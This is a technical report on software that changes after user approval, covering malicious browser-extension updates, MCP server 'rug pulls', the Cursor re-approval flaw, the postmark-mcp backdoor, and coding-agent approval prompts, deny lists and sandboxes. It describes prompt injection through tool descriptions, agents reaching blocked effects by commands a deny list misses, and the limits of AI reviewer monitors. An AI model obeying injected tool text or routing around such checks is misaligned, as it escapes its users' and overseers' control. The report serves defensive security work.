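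Many extensions have broad access from the start. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) examined the manifests of 119,152 Chrome and 37,631 Firefox extensions in March 2024 and found broad host permissions in 35.2% of them. Among those that could use the browser's cookie functions, 54.8% could access every cookie. Websites use cookies to keep people logged in, so someone who copies the right cookie can often get into an account without its password.

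### Three extensions that turned on their users

The Great Suspender saved memory by pausing unused tabs, and had about two million users. McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, recounts how its creator, Dean Oemcke, transferred it to a new maintainer in June 2020. The announcement mentioned a purchase but didn't name the new maintainer. In October the new owner, who had received the store account with Oemcke's consent, released a version that downloaded and ran a script from a domain posing as an analytics service. Google removed the extension as malware on 4 February 2021. Exactly what the script did remains unclear, because the server sent a harmless version to anyone who requested it directly.

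An outsider gained control of Cyberhaven's publishing account and changed its extension's code, although the extension never changed owner. The company sells software that stops employees from moving business data to insecure places, and the extension watches for such transfers in the browser. On 24 December 2024, a phishing email led an employee to a genuine Google authorisation page, where the employee unknowingly gave the attacker's application access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. Cyberhaven (2024) reports that the attacker never obtained the employee's Google password. The attacker copied the existing extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4, which passed Google's review.

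The malicious code was active from 1:32 a.m. on 25 December to 2:50 a.m. on 26 December (UTC), a little over 25 hours, according to *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024). It collected Facebook account details and cookies, apparently to gain access to advertising accounts. Early reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024), gave the extensions' total number of users, but only browsers that updated during those 25 hours received the malicious version.

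Other companies' extensions were part of the same campaign. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites investigators at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, who identified over 30 others as potentially compromised, with more than 2.6 million users in total. That figure probably overstates the number of victims. Carnegie Mellon University's *Google Chrome Extensions Vulnerabilities* (2025) also describes more than 30 suspect extensions, but reports that only 20 stole credentials after attackers phished their developers. The others contained a dubious tracking library that complied with Google's policies.

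In the ShadyPanda case, neither the owner nor the account seems to have changed. On 1 December 2025, the security company Koi described five extensions from a group it calls ShadyPanda. Three of them dated from 2018 and 2019, and all five worked as advertised for years. The best known, Clean Master, had over 200,000 installations and carried Google's "Featured" and "Verified" labels. In mid-2024, when the five had more than 300,000 installations in total, their publisher released an update that made them download and run new instructions every hour. The extensions also sent users' browsing histories to the group's servers.

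News reports usually put the number of affected users at 4.3 million. About four million of them used five other extensions from the same publisher, including WeTab, which replaces the browser's new-tab page and has three million installations. Koi reports that WeTab sends browsing histories, searches and mouse clicks to servers in China, but it doesn't describe an earlier, harmless version. The smaller figure of 300,000 is therefore a better count of users whose extension changed after they approved it. Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked* reports that Google and Microsoft have confirmed the extensions are gone from their stores.

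Google reviews updates as well as initial submissions, and it periodically re-examines published extensions. Koi, which sells extension monitoring, therefore overstates the problem when it blames stores for reviewing extensions at submission and then not watching them. But reviews can miss malicious updates. Cyberhaven's passed one, and the ShadyPanda update presumably did too.

### What Manifest V3 lets a reviewer see

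The script that The Great Suspender downloaded was not in its store package, so reviewers had no chance to read it. *Manifest V3*, a new version of Chrome's extension format that Google announced in 2020, forbids this. Under Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3*, a reviewer must be able to tell everything an extension does from the code its developer submitted. Extensions may not load scripts from elsewhere, run downloaded text as code, or contain an interpreter for complex commands from a server, "even if those commands are fetched as data". Apple's rule on downloaded code has much the same purpose.

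Chrome enforces part of this ban itself by blocking external scripts in an extension's own pages by default. As on the iPhone, an interpreter can get around this block. According to Koi, the ShadyPanda extensions ran their hourly instructions through a 158-kilobyte JavaScript interpreter to do so. Enforcing the ban against interpreters therefore depends on a reviewer noticing them.

The rule still helps reviewers considerably. If a developer follows it, all the instructions are in one package, which a reviewer can compare with the previous version. Months later, an investigator can still examine the code that users ran. McConnell expected the rule to make attacks like the one on The Great Suspender much easier to identify, but not to stop a case like Nano Defender. That extension had more than 200,000 users, and after its developer sold it, the buyers immediately began collecting users' personal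 data. Harmful code can be entirely inside the package, as it was in the Cyberhaven update.

Comparing versions can also be difficult. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) traces an extension called DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant, whose versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2 were harmless. Version 3.0.1 added malicious functions and the address of the attacker's server. Its developer had also re-obfuscated the code, although Google had banned obfuscation years earlier. As a result, most of the differences between versions were meaningless, and the important ones were hard to find. Obfuscation would interfere less with a comparison of what the two versions do than with a comparison of their text.

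Manifest V3 makes an exception for *user scripts*, small pieces of code that change how a web page looks or works. People write these themselves or download them, and run them through a manager such as Tampermonkey. The manager's developer can't include scripts that users haven't written yet, so Chrome provides the User Scripts API for running them. A script that an AI model has just written for the user can run the same way.

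Users used to enable user scripts by switching on Chrome's developer mode, which applied to every extension at once. Lulejian (2025) explains in *Enabling chrome.userScripts in Chrome Extensions is changing* that once developer mode was on, any newly installed extension with the right permission could also run user scripts, perhaps without the user realising. Since version 138, Chrome has had a separate switch for each extension, which is off by default for new installations. Turning it on approves the script manager, but Chrome doesn't ask again for each script the manager runs.

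Two smaller exceptions let an extension run remote code. It can use Chrome's debugging functions, but Chrome shows a warning bar while it does so. It can also run the code in a sandboxed frame, a part of a page that Chrome cuts off from the extension's special functions. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* explains that this isolation greatly reduces the risk.

### The same code with different settings

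Manifest V3 lets extensions fetch data, including settings. A developer might use settings to test two designs on different groups of users, or to turn off a feature that has broken. According to a reply in *Serious Issues with MV3 Restrictions*, a thread on the Chromium extensions forum, a server's response may switch a packaged feature on or off, or change the parameters of a function. All the code must already be in the package, but the server can control which parts of it run and with what inputs.

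Suppose the expense program were an extension that reads receipts from a travel website. Its developer includes a troubleshooting feature that sends the whole receipt to the currency server, but keeps it switched off through a setting on their own server. A reviewer can see the feature and might reasonably accept it. Months later, the developer changes the setting, and the extension starts sending every user's receipts to the currency server. Because the extension's files are the same, Chrome has no update to install, the store has nothing to review, and even hash pinning would not detect the change.

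The Cyberhaven attack worked in a similar way. The malicious code in version 24.10.4 first downloaded a configuration file that specified which website to target and where to send the data. On the machines that Cyberhaven first examined, the target was Facebook. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) reports that a tiny fraction of affected machines had a different file, which listed ChatGPT addresses. Cyberhaven and Booz Allen Hamilton each analysed the code with this file and found that it couldn't send any information. They suspect that the file came from another compromised extension in the same campaign. A reviewer who merely ran version 24.10.4 with the ChatGPT file would have seen no theft, even though the same code stole data with the Facebook file.

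Google requires that reviewers be able to determine an extension's full functionality, and may reject the extension if they can't. But configuration can be hard to distinguish from code. A file that turns on one feature is clearly a setting, but one that specifies which sites to read, which parts of each page to copy and where to send them is close to a program, even if every step it selects was in the package from the start.

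### How often extensions change for the worse

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) uses historical data from ChromeStats, a service that tracks the store, and finds that only about 60% of extensions stay in it for a year. Extensions it classes as "security-noteworthy" remain for years, however, and affect almost 350 million users. That category is broad, so the figure is weak evidence of how many extensions were safe at first and became dangerous later.

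*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) tested the review process by measuring how similar extensions are to one another. It found that 86% of the extensions that broke the store's rules closely resembled ones Google had already vetted, and that Google took months or years to remove them. Reviewers apparently missed things they had seen before, so there is little reason to expect them to catch a well-disguised change in a popular extension.

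In *Time Is of the Essence*, Olsson (2026) looked at the timing of updates instead of their content. Attackers who run many extensions can use different code, domains and developer names for each, but they still tend to update them together. Olsson grouped extensions by their update histories from 2022 to 2025 and found a campaign of 146 that sent users to malicious advertising. Nobody had previously reported 65 of these, which had over two million users between them. An extension can run code whenever it updates, and these extensions did so to open the attackers' web pages. The updates often changed almost nothing, so a reviewer who looked only at what was new in each version would have found very little.

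These figures don't show what share of extensions change owner or purpose, though extensions are clearly still being sold. The Hacker News (2026) reports on two extensions, QuickLens and ShotBird, that turned malicious after changing owners early in 2026. QuickLens's developer listed it on ExtensionHub, a marketplace for extensions, two days after publishing it. ShotBird had only 800 users but had received Google's "Featured" label.

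### Silent updates or another prompt

The main argument for silent updates is that they deliver security fixes quickly. If users were prompted to update, most would delay and some would never do it. After the Cyberhaven attack, Chrome installed the repaired version, 24.10.5, automatically, as it had the malicious one. Without automatic updates, a fix may not reach most users, as happened with The Great Suspender. Its new owner published a version without the malicious script after about a month, but the earlier version appears to have disabled automatic updates, so most users kept the script until Google removed the extension.

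A prompt at every update would also give users very little information, since it would usually list the same permissions as before, as it would for the rewritten expense program. Someone with fifteen extensions that each update monthly would see a prompt every two days, and would probably soon accept them all without reading them.

It makes more sense to ask users when something unusual happens, such as a change of owner. classvsoftware's *Under New Management*, itself a browser extension, alerts users when one of their extensions is transferred to a new owner, which they would otherwise not know. Such an alert could have warned users of The Great Suspender, QuickLens and ShotBird. Ownership changes far less often than code, so users would have more reason to read the alert. It would not have helped in the Cyberhaven or ShadyPanda cases, and a seller could try to avoid it by handing over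 the whole developer account.

Waiting a few days before installing updates would help against attacks that somebody notices quickly. Company administrators can already hold an extension at a chosen version. A two-day delay would have skipped the malicious Cyberhaven release, but it would not have stopped ShadyPanda's update, which went undiscovered for more than a year. The delay would also hold back security fixes, and it works only if other people install the update first and somebody examines it.

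Cyberhaven complained that the Chrome Web Store didn't let it sign its own extension. According to Ting, the attacker never got the company's signing keys, so requiring Cyberhaven's signature would probably have stopped the malicious upload. The company planned to host the extension itself, have its other software verify the extension's integrity, and let customers control when they received updates. This protects against a stolen account, but not against a publisher like ShadyPanda, which could sign its own malicious update.

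Users and developers can also limit what an update could do. Chrome lets users withhold an extension's access to some sites, and developers can request temporary access to the current tab, which ends when the user closes it or moves to another site. A later update has the same limits unless the user agrees to more access. These limits would suit a cache cleaner such as Clean Master, which has no obvious need to read every page, but not Cyberhaven's extension, which can catch data leaving the company only on the sites it is allowed to watch.

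## Cursor and tool servers that change after approval

Chrome installs every extension update itself, so it can at least compare the new version's permissions with the old ones. AI applications often have no such step when their tools change. Many of these applications find and call tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and other large AI companies have since adopted. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools for tasks such as sending email or searching a database. It can run on the user's computer or on someone else's. The part of the AI application that exchanges messages with the server is the *client*.

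### What the user approves

To add a local server, the user or an installer adds an entry to a configuration file with the server's name, the command that starts it and the command's arguments. For a remote server, a web address replaces the command and arguments. The client then requests the server's list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an *input schema*, which defines what a call to the tool may contain. The client passes all this to the AI model, which determines when to call a tool and what the call contains.

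Suppose the currency server from the expense example becomes an MCP server with one tool, `get_rate`, whose schema accepts a date and a currency code. The application shows the server's command or address, and the user approves it. The user may later approve the tool too, often for all future calls. Neither prompt shows the code that will run, and several things can change after approval.

| What can change | Who can change it | What the user saw |
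|---|---|---|
| The launch command | Anyone who can edit the configuration file | The command, if the application displayed it |
| The tools' descriptions and schemas | Whoever publishes or runs the server | Usually a name and a description |
| The package that the command downloads | The package's publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account | The package's name |
| The behaviour of a remote service | The service's operator | The address |

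A new description can do harm even if the code stays the same, because the model reads it and may follow instructions in it. If the new description of `get_rate` included an instruction to send the full text of the receipt, the agent might well send it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, uses the common term "rug pull" for a server that becomes malicious after gaining users' trust. Its examples include changes that are each too small to raise suspicion.

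Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the public MCP registry's records of 21,643 servers in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. In 40.6% of these, the description or destination had changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same. That figure includes harmless rewording, so it's a poor measure of danger. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. Some had probably just changed hosting company, but Kraishan did not contact the addresses to find out. Kraishan also could not count changes to tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them.

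### An approval tied to a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It can read its MCP configuration from a file in the project folder, which programmers usually share through a repository, so everyone on the project gets the same tools. When one programmer edits the file, the others receive the new version the next time they synchronise.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, examined how Cursor handled these edits. Their title, *CVE-2025-54136*, is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Cursor asked for approval the first time it found a server entry, but it attached the approval to the entry's name. When the user next opened the project, Cursor ran whatever command the entry now contained, so anyone who could change the file could replace the command the user had approved. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use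 flaw, with the name of a configuration entry in place of a file name.

The substituted command ran with the user's own rights every time the project opened. On a programmer's computer, those rights often cover source code and passwords for cloud services. But the attacker first needed write access to either a repository branch the user was working on or files on the user's computer, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025). A dishonest colleague, or someone who had stolen a colleague's account, would have had such access. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10.

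Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. GCVE's public record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), followed on 1 August, and Check Point published its account on 5 August. Cursor's release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

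Asking users to approve a change as small as a single space is excessive, but the rule is simple, and Cursor doesn't have to judge which edits matter. Configuration files also change rarely enough for users to tolerate the prompts.

Cursor's own agent could edit the same file. In a related flaw, CVE-2025-54135, Cursor did not ask for approval when its agent created an MCP configuration file, so a prompt injection could make the agent add a new server and run code through it, SecurityWeek reports. Requiring re-approval after edits would not have been enough, because there was no earlier approval to misuse. Cursor also had to require approval for creating the file.

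### Pinning a configuration entry

Cursor's corrected behaviour is what hash pinning of the entry would produce. Suppose the expense program's user approves this entry:

```json
"currency": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["currency-rates@latest"]
}
```

The command `npx` downloads a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and runs it. Here it fetches the latest version of `currency-rates`, an invented package. When the user approves the entry, the client computes a fingerprint of the entry's text, say one beginning `4b7e`, and stores it. Before each launch, the client computes the fingerprint again and, if it has changed, asks the user to approve the entry again.

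| Later event | Fingerprint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague replaces the command | Different | The client asks again |
| Somebody adds a space | Different | The client asks again, unnecessarily |
| The publisher releases a new version of `currency-rates` | `4b7e` | The new version runs without a prompt |
| The package starts using a new version of another package | `4b7e` | The new code runs without a prompt |

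The third case is easy to fix. If the entry names an exact version, such as `currency-rates@2.3.0`, updating the package requires editing the entry, which changes the fingerprint. The fourth is harder, because a package often accepts a range of versions for the other packages it needs. A strict client would therefore have to fingerprint every file it downloads. It would also hold back security fixes until the user approved them, which is also a problem with browser extensions.

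A remote server's entry gives the client an address instead of software to download, and the operator can replace the software behind that address at any time. An unchanged version number reported by the server is only weak evidence that the software is the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded the answers of tools on 16 MCP servers and repeated the same calls over several weeks. In every repeat from day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from the original ones, although the recorded version of every server was unchanged.

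Some of these differences had innocent causes. One of the tools reports current conditions, which vary. After 69 days, an eighth tool changed its answers because of a change on the researchers' own machine. Repeated test calls can show that a tool's answers have changed, but somebody still has to find out why. The calls also offer some defence. When the researchers simulated a rug pull across 16 tasks, a check based on such calls reduced the share of corrupted results from 6.3% to 1.7%.

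### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, keeps the code for its MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 someone copied the code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. Postmark, which was not involved, says the publisher built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the backdoor was a single line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email.

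The publisher built trust quickly. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. The security company Koi discovered the theft, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of unsafe packages, dates from 26 September. SC Media reports 1,500 downloads a week, but the number of victims is unclear because one person or automated system can download a package many times. The stolen messages could include password reset links, which the publisher could have used to take over other accounts.

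Pinning the configuration entry would not have helped anyone whose entry fetched the latest version, because the entry stayed the same. The added line also didn't require changes to the tools' names, descriptions or schemas. The MCP specification recommends that clients show users a tool call's contents before sending it, partly to prevent data leaks. But the client can show only what the model passed to the server, and the server added the extra recipient afterwards.

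A sandbox would probably have missed it too. An email server needs to contact Postmark, and a blind copy can travel in the same request as the original message. The user had approved sending the email, and that permission didn't limit who else received it.

Pinning an exact version would have protected people who had installed version 1.0.15 or earlier, until they updated. Someone who first installed the package on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version. Comparing its code with the previous version's would have shown one new line with a stranger's email address, which would have been fairly easy to notice. Checking the publisher would have been easier still, because Postmark had never released its MCP server on npm.

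### Pinning the tools as well

A client can also fingerprint what a server offers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for enterprise software, includes a hash of each tool's description and schema to reveal later changes. This catches a `get_rate` tool that is changed to require receipts as input, but exact fingerprints can produce a great many approval prompts.

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) estimated how many new approvals a client would request if it pinned tool descriptions and schemas. They collected 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and compared each release with the next one in their sample. The client would have requested 2,004 new approvals over 565 updates. Popular third-party servers accounted for 1,895 of these over 228 updates. That is about eight prompts per update, not counting prompts for newly added tools, and few users would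 read them all.

Programmers usually judge an update by its compatibility, meaning whether every old call still works. A client that asked the user only about incompatible changes would have asked 617 times, but often about the wrong changes. One server in the study, Desktop Commander, runs commands on the user's computer. Its version 0.1.35 let the agent choose which program would interpret a command. Old calls still worked, so a compatibility check would not have flagged the change, even though the same command can do different things in different interpreters.

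The researchers propose asking whether the new schema permits anything that the approved one did not. Let *S* be the approved schema, *S′* the new one, and *K* the inputs that affect what a tool can do, such as a destination address. Write π<sub>K</sub>[*S*] for all the combinations of values that *S* allows for those inputs. The approval survives if

π<sub>K</sub>[*S′*] ⊆ π<sub>K</sub>[*S*],

that is, if every combination allowed now was already allowed before. By default the client counts every input as belonging to *K*, so a server can't avoid the check by giving a dangerous input an innocent name.

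Suppose `get_rate` accepts a date and a currency code and rejects any other field. If a new version also accepts an optional `receipt_text`, it allows calls that the approved version rejected, so the client prompts the user for approval. If the new version supports fewer currencies, the client doesn't prompt the user, even though some old calls will fail. But if the original schema had accepted arbitrary extra fields, adding `receipt_text` would allow no new calls, because the user had already approved a tool that could receive the whole receipt.

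Under this rule the client would have prompted for approval 645 times, about a third as often as with exact pinning. Ameur and colleagues found 580 compatible changes, of which 412 widened what some input could contain. At least 76 added or widened an input that affects what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Most of these came from a few servers, so they don't show how common such changes are across MCP. Ameur and colleagues also examined eight clients and security scanners and found none that prompted for approval again when a tool's schema widened, though they could not determine this for two of them.

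In a staged test, neither exact pinning nor the new rule helped when a server changed its behaviour but kept the same schema. The line added to `postmark-mcp` is this kind of change.

### The seconds between tool calls

A client could check everything about a server at launch and still act on outdated information during a task. Lilienthal and Hong created TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks, to study this shorter gap between checking and acting. They used it to test three countermeasures, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model.

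*Prompt rewriting* rephrases the user's request to discourage the agent from checking something early and relying on the result later. It reduced the number of tasks with a vulnerable plan from 55 to 53. The researchers suggest that the requests were already so explicit that the agent had few other ways to carry them out, even after rewording.

In *state integrity monitoring*, GPT-4o first lists risky pairs of tools based on the tools' descriptions. A monitor then follows the agent's calls and stops the agent before it completes one of these pairs. This detector missed most of the vulnerable cases.

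The researchers call merging a risky pair into one operation *tool fusing*. With all three countermeasures in place, the gap between calls again almost disappeared, but the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell only from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is roughly eight runs against five, so the drop may be partly luck.

Fusing works well once somebody has identified a risky pair, so the small overall gain suggests that the pairs are hard to find. Tool descriptions alone are evidently a poor guide, because the risk also depends on the request and the agent's plan. The monitor's list also relies on descriptions that GPT-4o read earlier, so it could become wrong if a server later changed a tool. For some tasks, the service itself is a better place for the check. A calendar could reject a booking if the slot had changed since the agent read it, whatever the agent had planned.

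### Microsoft's requirements for Windows

An operating system can set conditions that a client alone cannot. In May 2025, Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced support for MCP in Windows 11 and listed five requirements for servers in the Windows MCP registry, which the company warned might change. By November, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025 furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers* (2025), the design included the registry, containment by default and a proxy to carry all traffic between agents and registered servers. Microsoft's technical documentation still describes a preview, in which the status of the five requirements varies.

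| Requirement of May 2025 | In the Windows preview |
|---|---|
| Servers must have signed code | Contained servers use Microsoft's MSIX package format, which normally requires a signature |
| Tool definitions can't change while the server runs | In effect for servers in default mode |
| Someone must test the server's exposed interfaces for security | Not among the listed conditions for running a contained server |
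| Servers must have a package identity, by which Windows recognises them | In effect by default, but users can switch on an exception |
| Servers must declare the privileges they need | Partly in effect, for access to the user's folders |

Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* requires the developer to list every tool in the server's package, and the running server must return exactly the same list. If the server changes a tool, a description or a schema without a matching change to the package, it can no longer run in default mode. This prevents a server from presenting harmless tools at installation and different ones later.

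The publisher can still release a new package with a new list, and the rule doesn't cover what a tool does internally. A Windows version of `postmark-mcp` could have added its line without breaking the rule.

Containment protects users more. Microsoft runs contained servers under a separate user account, without direct access to the user's files, passwords or open windows. Elsewhere, a local MCP server commonly runs with the same rights as the application that started it. Microsoft says that servers without a package identity are unavailable through the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors".

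Contained servers can still use the internet, and permission to read files belongs to the application, not to each server, so if the user lets one server read their documents, every other server used by the same application can read them too. Suppose the expense program's user installs a receipt-sorting server and gives it access to the documents folder. If the currency server runs through the same application, it gets the same access, even though it needs only a date and a currency code. A later update to the currency server could then read the documents without a new prompt.

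### What the MCP specification requires

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated 28 July 2026, explicitly allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send them to every client that has subscribed, and the client can then request the new list. The rules on tools don't require the client to compare the two lists or ask the user for approval again. The MCP project plans the next version of the specification for 30 March 2027.

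Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that clients must now opt in to notices that a server's tool list has changed. Each list also comes with a suggested period for reusing a saved copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. These features help an honest server keep its clients up to date, but a dishonest server can leave out the notice. If the client doesn't compare the old and new lists, its user may never learn that a tool has changed.

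The rules are stricter when a user first installs a local server. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command in full, warn that running it may be dangerous and wait for explicit approval. This applies only to new installations, so it would not have prevented the Cursor flaw, where the user saw and approved the first command. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends running the server in a sandbox but does not require it.

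The standard also requires applications to obtain explicit consent before they call any tool, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The application's developer decides how long consent lasts and what it applies to.

There are good reasons to let tools change. In *MCP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user complained that Cursor's command-line version ignored notices of tool changes until the session restarted. The user wanted a server to start with a single tool for finding others and add those as the agent needed them, so that the model would have less text to process. Requiring approval for each added tool would remove much of the benefit.

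A proposal called SEP-1766 would add fingerprints of tool definitions to MCP, so that administrators could approve particular versions. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a separate software project, reports that the proposal was still open on 1 May 2026. The proposal isn't among the changes listed for the July specification. MCP Hangar's developers decided to build the feature into their own product without waiting for the standard.

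## Coding agents: approval prompts and operating system sandboxes

Asking the user again after every change works for a configuration file, which may stay the same for weeks, but a coding agent edits files every few seconds and runs them almost at once. With agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a programmer describes a task, and the agent reads the project, changes its code and runs commands in a terminal to test the result. The code editor Zed has a similar agent built in.

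All three products combine approval rules, which determine when the agent must ask, with a sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach.

### What an approved command covers

When an agent proposes a command, the application first checks it against a set of rules. Chen and Lin (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *One Goal, Many Commands*. A *deny list* blocks certain commands and overrides everything else. An *allow list* lets other commands run without a prompt. Commands that match neither list go to the user or, in some newer products, to a second AI model for a decision. Users often extend the allow list as they work by telling the application not to ask about a command again.

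Some of these rules are quite safe. For example, OpenAI (2026) describes a rule its staff use with Codex that lets the agent list and view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. The agent didn't write the GitHub program and has no ordinary reason to change it, so the approval covers much the same behaviour every time.

Permission to run the tests is different. Suppose the user lets the agent test the expense program whenever it likes with `pytest`, a common tool that finds and runs Python tests. The agent then changes how the program reads blurred scans, rewrites one of the tests to match, and runs `pytest`. The user approved that command, but it now runs code the agent has just written. As in the Cursor flaw, the approval is tied to a name rather than to the code that runs. But nothing has gone wrong here, because people run tests to find out what changed code does.

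Hash pinning doesn't help much, because between runs the agent almost always changes some of the files that `pytest` executes, and the approval would lapse each time. In practice, a user who always allows `pytest` has approved any Python code that the agent can put in the project folder. Always allowing a command that builds the project or runs a script stored in it has the same effect.

### Why deny lists leak

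The author of a deny list usually wants to prevent an effect, such as the deletion of a folder or the display of a password file. But a rule can check only the text of a command. Chen and Lin put this formally. A rule is a function *r*(*c*, *a*) of a command *c* and its arguments *a*, and its value is either "block" or "don't block". An operation is a function *o* that takes the machine from its old state *s* to a new one,

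*s′* = *o*(*s*).

Many commands can carry out the same operation, but the rule does not check which operation a command performs. A list is fragile if it misses a command that performs an operation it is meant to block.

To measure how common this is, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 deny lists containing 13,332 rules from public projects on GitHub. For each list, a language model proposed operations that its author probably meant to prevent and other commands that would perform them. A test program then ran the proposals in a sandbox and compared the files before and after. If a proposal failed, the model received the result and tried again. The count is fairly reliable because it includes only bypasses that worked in the sandbox.

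Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. Rashidi says the figure depends on the class of bypass considered. The test covered only seven kinds of file operation, including reading, writing and deleting, so it did not measure network rules.

Some list authors had not thought of less familiar commands. Others had left out commands with many uses because blocking them would also have blocked ordinary work. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average, and its author would have to keep updating it as people installed new software. Anthropic's list for Claude Code's auto mode, which picks out commands that a second model must review, also had a gap, which the researchers reported to the company.

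Zed has long offered rules of this kind and still recommends them as guidance for an agent that is trying to cooperate. But an agent that can write and run programs can produce nearly any effect without using the forbidden command. It may do this without malice, while looking for another way to finish its task after the first one failed.

If a deny list misses a command and no allow rule covers it, the user still gets an approval prompt.

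### How carefully people answer prompts

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most prompts, and the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the agent's general direction, which only works if they notice when it goes off course.

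*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about letting it access the internet and connected services, which 36% often approved without close review.

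Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with approval prompts. About half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because the finished code may look correct even after a command deletes a database or sends a receipt to a stranger. Logs of the agents' actions could reveal this, but only 20% of the developers kept or examined them.

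Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect warnings to fix the problem, though it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

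The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and the volunteers don't represent all developers. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to review prompts less closely, and the researchers found no sign that they used more safeguards to make up for it. Quick approval could be defended when a good sandbox limits the damage, since there is less to check, but the survey doesn't suggest that people reason this way. Developers who read the *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, tended to review several risky actions more closely, including destructive commands.

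A second model can also answer the prompts. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of the actions that go beyond the user's request, before they run. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar reviewer in Codex for actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. If that reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't go ahead. Using a model avoids the problem of users getting tired of prompts, but the model can misjudge an action, and misleading text can influence it.

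Sandboxing reduces the number of approval prompts. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, prompts fell by 84%, because commands with very limited access no longer needed individual approval.

### What the operating system enforces

A program can open a file or a network connection only by making a request, called a *system call*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The kernel can refuse the request, which is how a sandbox enforces its limits.

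On a Mac, all three products use Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. The application starts each command with a profile that limits which files the command can read or write and what it can connect to. Any program the command starts has the same limits, so the profile for `pytest` also covers the tests and whatever they launch.

On Linux, the three products use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the computer, in which most folders are read-only or missing. Codex adds seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. Landlock, another kernel feature, lets a program restrict its own access to files and network ports without an administrator's help.

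People want to limit network access by site name, but the kernel works with numerical addresses. Claude Code and Zed therefore send a command's web traffic through a *proxy*, a small program outside the sandbox that checks the requested site against a list. Anthropic says that tools that don't use the proxy, such as most database software, can't connect even to an approved site. The proxy normally doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it could let the expense program contact the currency server but couldn't detect whether the program sent just a date or a whole receipt.

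| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on at first? | No | Yes | Yes, since version 1.14 |
| Where can commands write? | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace, including temporary folders | The project folders and a temporary location |
| What can they contact? | Nothing until the user allows a site | Nothing until the user turns the network on | Nothing until the user allows it |
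| What happens on Windows? | Sandbox only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux layer | Own Windows sandbox, or WSL2 | Sandbox only inside WSL |

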